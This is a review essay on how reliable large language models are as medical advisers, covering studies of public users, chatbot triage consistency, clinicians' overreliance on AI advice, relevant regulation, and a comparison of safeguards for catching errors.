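In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems ranging from hay fever to bleeding around the brain. For each problem, participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before answering) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine.

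When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases. In conversations with participants, the models named one in only 66% to 73%. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 35% of the time, whichever model they used, and the control group did significantly better. The models alone chose the right action 56% of the time on average. Participants with a model chose it less than 45% of the time, about the same as the control group.

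The scoring explains part of the gap in naming conditions, because an answer needed only one correct condition to count and a model can easily list several. But much of the information was lost in the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them and found that in 16, the user's first message left out something the model needed. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists were shorter, but only 39% of the conditions on them were relevant, so people chose among the suggestions barely better than chance.

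Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions and found almost no relationship between a model's score on a topic and how well its users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Simulated patients, played by a model in place of the participants, did not reproduce the participants' results. They named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

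Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. This is a failure of invariance, or close to one. Neither participant could have noticed it, because each saw only one answer. A single pair of messages can't show how often this happens, and the models date from 2024.

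### Newer chatbots and urgent symptoms

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent chatbots in July 2026. The researchers asked each chatbot 150 questions about breathing problems through its ordinary website, then repeated all the questions in new chats about ten days later. A third of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, safe and suitably urgent, without knowing which chatbot had written it. They also judged whether a chatbot's two answers to the same question would lead a patient to act differently.

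| Model | Unacceptable first answers | Questions with clinically different answers | Emergencies treated as less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 18 of 150 | 9 of 150 | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 of 150 | 16 of 150 | 8 of 50 |
| Grok 4.1 | 39 of 150 | 23 of 150 | 11 of 50 |

A patient can learn only a limited amount by asking the same chatbot twice. ChatGPT-5.5 gave 18 unacceptable first answers but changed its advice on only 9 questions, so on at least 9 of the 18, the second answer would have led the patient to do much the same thing. The same calculation gives at least 12 such questions for Gemini and at least 16 for Grok.

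Outright contradictions were rare. ChatGPT had one, Gemini three and Grok five. Xiao and colleagues could not tell whether random sampling or an unannounced update caused the differences between rounds, since the companies control both. All three chatbots did best on low-risk questions and worst on emergencies. ChatGPT's share of acceptable answers fell from 96% on low-risk questions to 78% on emergencies. The researchers deliberately included many emergencies, so the error rates would probably be lower for the questions people usually ask.

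In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its advice on how urgently to seek care, using 60 short cases, each presented in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

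In 33 of 64 responses (52%) about two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the service never underestimated the urgency. The 52% failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would miss emergencies in general.

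The asthma responses are more informative about reasoning. In one explanation, the model correctly identified a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then played this down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The model would have received full marks on an exam question about what raised carbon dioxide means.

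Reassurance from other people also affected the advice, but only in borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were reasonable. In those cases, the recommendation shifted in 13% of responses with a reassuring remark and 3% of those without one. Nearly all the shifted recommendations were still medically acceptable, and a relative's impression can be weak evidence of how ill someone is. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test did not establish that Black and white patients received the same advice. The margin of error allowed for urgency being underestimated 14 percentage points more often for Black patients than for white ones.

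The clearest failure of invariance involved a 27-year-old who reported thoughts of taking an overdose. A banner with crisis line details appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only his symptoms, but in none when Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results, which don't make a suicidal patient any safer. Separate software may control the banner, in which case its absence is weak evidence about the model's reasoning, but the patient still isn't shown the crisis line.

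### Doctors with access to a model

Doctors know better than patients what to tell a language model, but early trials found that using one helped them little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial found that GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other work suggests that the benefit may be greater when doctors have training or when the model is part of a planned diagnostic routine.

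How the model presents its answer may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

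Doctors who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than the control group by 12.2 percentage points. The gain was 5.0 points for doctors who saw a single diagnosis and 2.5 for those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, and both of these gains could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors find and correct a model's errors.

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning may have done best because they received the most accurate advice, and the data from Spitzer and colleagues support this simpler explanation at least as well. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% for the first diagnosis on its list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the single diagnosis 30.6% of the time, so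 the longer explanation apparently did not help them reject wrong answers. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, although this removed many of the cases in which the format could have made a difference.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured whether patients recovered, which written cases cannot show, among 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Most of the staff who see patients there are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a language model that automatically checked their notes and suggested improvements.

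Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. Few treatments fail in primary care, so even perfect advice could prevent only a few failures per hundred patients.

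Expert reviewers did see an improvement in the records of 2,000 visits. With the model, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same network of clinics found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with an almost identical tool. Better records may reflect better care, but the model comments on the same notes that the reviewers read, so some of the improvement may be in what clinical officers wrote down rather than in what they did for the patient.

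### Whether users catch wrong advice

The Kenyan clinics also provide evidence about how staff respond to bad suggestions. In 2024, they used an earlier version of the tool, based on GPT-4o, which clinical officers had to open themselves. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers used the tool. Its advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the visits but included a potentially harmful recommendation in 115, or 7.8%. Officers followed that recommendation fully in 25 of these and partly in another 42. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

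The physicians found safety concerns in the clinical officers' first notes in 547 visits, and the tool led to a full or partial correction in 118 of them. The harmful suggestions were therefore more likely to reach the final record than these notes were to improve. This comparison is rough because some of the concerns were minor and the tool may not have raised all of them.

In the later trial, staff often failed to act on good advice. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases. A model that scores well when tested alone can therefore still do little for patients, because staff follow some of its bad advice and fail to act on much of its good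 advice.

Training doctors about AI does not prevent overreliance. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. One group saw correct suggestions, and the other saw suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group that saw the errors did significantly worse. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians worked at several institutions in Pakistan, where the trial ran from June to August 2025.

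Experience only partly protects professionals from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Each suggestion was a category, with no persuasive text. The review found no study that directly tested the common worry that a language model's fluent explanations make overreliance worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably prevent overreliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

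Overreliance is not inevitable in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The specialists' notes on these patients were statistically indistinguishable from notes on the other patients, so there was no sign that specialists copied the chatbot's assessments. This also means that the chatbot had no detectable effect on the decisions they recorded.

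In the experiments with planted errors, each error was in a single answer, where an attentive doctor could have found it. Contradictions between answers are harder to notice because the two answers usually appear in different chats, often with different people, and even an attentive user would have to ask a second question to detect one.

### What the rules require

Current rules cover accuracy and human review much more than whether a system's answers agree with one another. The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to covering such agreement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their developers must state their accuracy in the instructions for use.

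It is unclear how much coherence this requires. A system that is right about 90% of patients this month and 90% next month is consistent in one sense, even if its answers change for many patients. The reference to inconsistencies could cover those changes, but the Act sets no limit on them and does not require developers to check whether the probabilities of related events are consistent with each other. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust its output too much.

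As adopted, the Act classifies systems as high-risk according to their intended use. The list includes assessing whether people are creditworthy, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and helping courts to interpret facts and law. It therefore covers a bank's credit model but generally not a lawyer's private use of a chatbot. Many AI systems in medical devices count as high-risk under a separate provision. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a law that amended the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

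In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software as a device, but the 21st Century Cures Act (2016) exempts some programs that support the decisions of doctors and other health professionals. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients. One condition is that doctors can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. This condition is harder to apply to a language model than to a program that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can look up the guideline, while a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

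The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that lawyers' duty of competence requires a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do. Lawyers must also check the tool's output, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it summarises.

Such a sample measures accuracy on the documents and instructions the lawyer happened to try. In Bloomberg Law's *If LLMs Can't Do Formal Reasoning, Lawyers Should Be Wary* (2024), Keith Porcaro of Duke University argues that lawyers should test tools repeatedly, with many variations of each problem. Clients often don't know which parts of their story matter, so a legal tool has to cope with irrelevant details. He based his argument on an experiment by Apple researchers in which such details sharply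 lowered models' scores on school mathematics problems. The newest models' average scores are much less sensitive to such details, but individual answers can still change, so his advice remains sound.

### Which safeguard detects which failure

No single check detects every kind of failure, and some of the most convenient ones detect very little. The table compares the main options:

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can miss |
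|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again in a new chat | Random variation | Errors that the model repeats |
| Reword the question or remove irrelevant details | Answers that depend on wording or context | Errors that survive every wording |
| Ask related questions in separate chats and compare | Probabilities or choices that contradict one another | Answers that are coherent but wrong |
| Have the model write and run code for the calculation | Arithmetic mistakes and invented results | Wrong numbers at the start |
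| Ask a model from another company | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that models share |
| Ask an expert to review the answer | False claims, missing facts and unsuitable aims | Plausible errors, and contradictions with answers the expert hasn't seen |

A hospital needs both of the first two checks because they measure different things. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* tested both. Researchers had GPT-4 sort 391 simulated disaster victims by urgency from their descriptions, using nine prompts and repeating each combination of victim and prompt ten times, for a total of 35,190 decisions. The repetitions show how much GPT-4's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Comparing the nine prompts shows the effect of wording, which a hospital can't measure by repeating only its standard prompt.

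In the threshold example, the model might give 12% every time the doctor repeats the question, and the contradiction appears only when someone asks separately for the probability of no illness. Asking for both probabilities in one chat would probably hide it. Related questions are therefore best asked in separate chats to test the model, and in the same chat to get usable numbers.

To decide between 12% and 15%, the doctor can ask which base rate the model used and compare it with the clinic's own records. An experienced doctor might notice that the base rate came from the wrong population, an error that code cannot correct.

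A second model can help doctors decide which answers to examine more closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations.

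The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the gain cannot be credited to the other models alone. Other models also catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they may make themselves. The method should therefore work better for errors peculiar to one model, such as misreading an abbreviation, than for misconceptions common in medical writing.

Expert review covers the widest range of failures, but it is expensive and depends on experts remaining sceptical of advice that is usually right. A hospital can save their time for cases where a discrepancy could change the decision. It could ask the model for the probability of illness in several wordings, and for the probability of no illness, each in a separate chat. If the implied probabilities of illness are all well above 13%, or all well below it, the contradictions do not affect the treatment. If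 they fall on both sides, a doctor should look at the patient again or order another test. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would still pass this check, so experts also need to review a random sample of cases where all the answers agreed.
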